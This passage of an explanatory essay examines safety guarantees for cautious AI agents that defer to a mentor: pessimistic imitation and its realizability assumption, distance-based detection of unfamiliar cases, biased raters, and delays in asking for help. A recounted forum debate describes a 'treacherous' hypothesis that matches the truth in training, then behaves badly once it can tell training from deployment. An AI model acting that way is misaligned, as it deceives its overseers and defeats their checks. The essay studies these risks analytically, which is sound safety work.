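The pessimistic imitator becomes overconfident if the truth is missing from its hypotheses. Suppose a person chooses left and right equally often, but the imitator has only the two false hypotheses from the coin-tossing example, that the person goes left 40% or 70% of the time. After 20 choices, ten of each kind, both hypotheses are still in the leading set for $\alpha = 0.01$. The imitator goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 30%. After 200 balanced choices, only the 40% hypothesis remains,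 so the imitator never asks again and is permanently wrong.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that realizability is infeasible in many real settings. They haven't proved that a close approximation would be enough, but they think it plausible. If the best available hypothesis rarely leads to some disaster, the imitator may rarely cause it either.

Two researchers debated the realizability assumption on a forum. The first worried about a hypothesis that has a higher prior probability than the truth and matches it throughout training, but behaves badly afterwards. The second replied that, in a Bayesian analysis, realizability amounts to treating the real environment as a draw from the learner's prior. The second added that if designers also draw the training environments from that prior, the system can't tell training from deployment, and there is no distribution shift to exploit. The first thought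 that designers couldn't stop a competitive system from telling the two apart. The second said that the objection was then to realizability, not to Bayesian methods. The first agreed, but seriously questioned whether the assumption applies in practice.

The pessimistic imitator offers some protection against the treacherous hypothesis in that example. The hypothesis can rank above the truth without taking control, because the imitator asks for help where the two diverge. But the designers must set $\alpha$ well below the prior probability of the truth. They don't know that probability, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer no general way to estimate it.

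Using similarity instead of a prior means the designers have to get the distances between cases right. For example, if the risk of cancer jumped for spots larger than 3 mm, advice about a 3 mm spot could be dangerous if applied to a 3.1 mm one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answer that a good description of the two cases would then place them far apart, and that the agent needs only the distances, not the description itself. But they acknowledge that supplying those distances amounts to supplying a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

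For asking to be worthwhile, the person must also be less likely to be wrong than the system, as in the off-switch game. Plaut's agents can do about as well as their mentor, but the theorems don't guarantee anything better. With a misspecified reward, the people who answer may share the bias that caused the problem. Suppose DivDis had produced one reward model that scores quality and another that scores confidence, and raters compared answers on which the two disagree. If the plain answer is better by half a point but raters give a confident tone a full-point bonus, they will pick the confident answer 62% of the time, and the engineers will probably keep the model that scores confidence.

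Finally, asking for help only works if there is time to wait for an answer. The theorems count questions but include no penalty for waiting, and Trinh and Nguyen also left this penalty out of their agent's reward because it varies so much between uses. A doctor can review an uncertain scan the next morning. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 28 metres every second it waits for its driver, so it needs a safe action to take in the meantime, and it may be unable to identify one in an unfamiliar situation.
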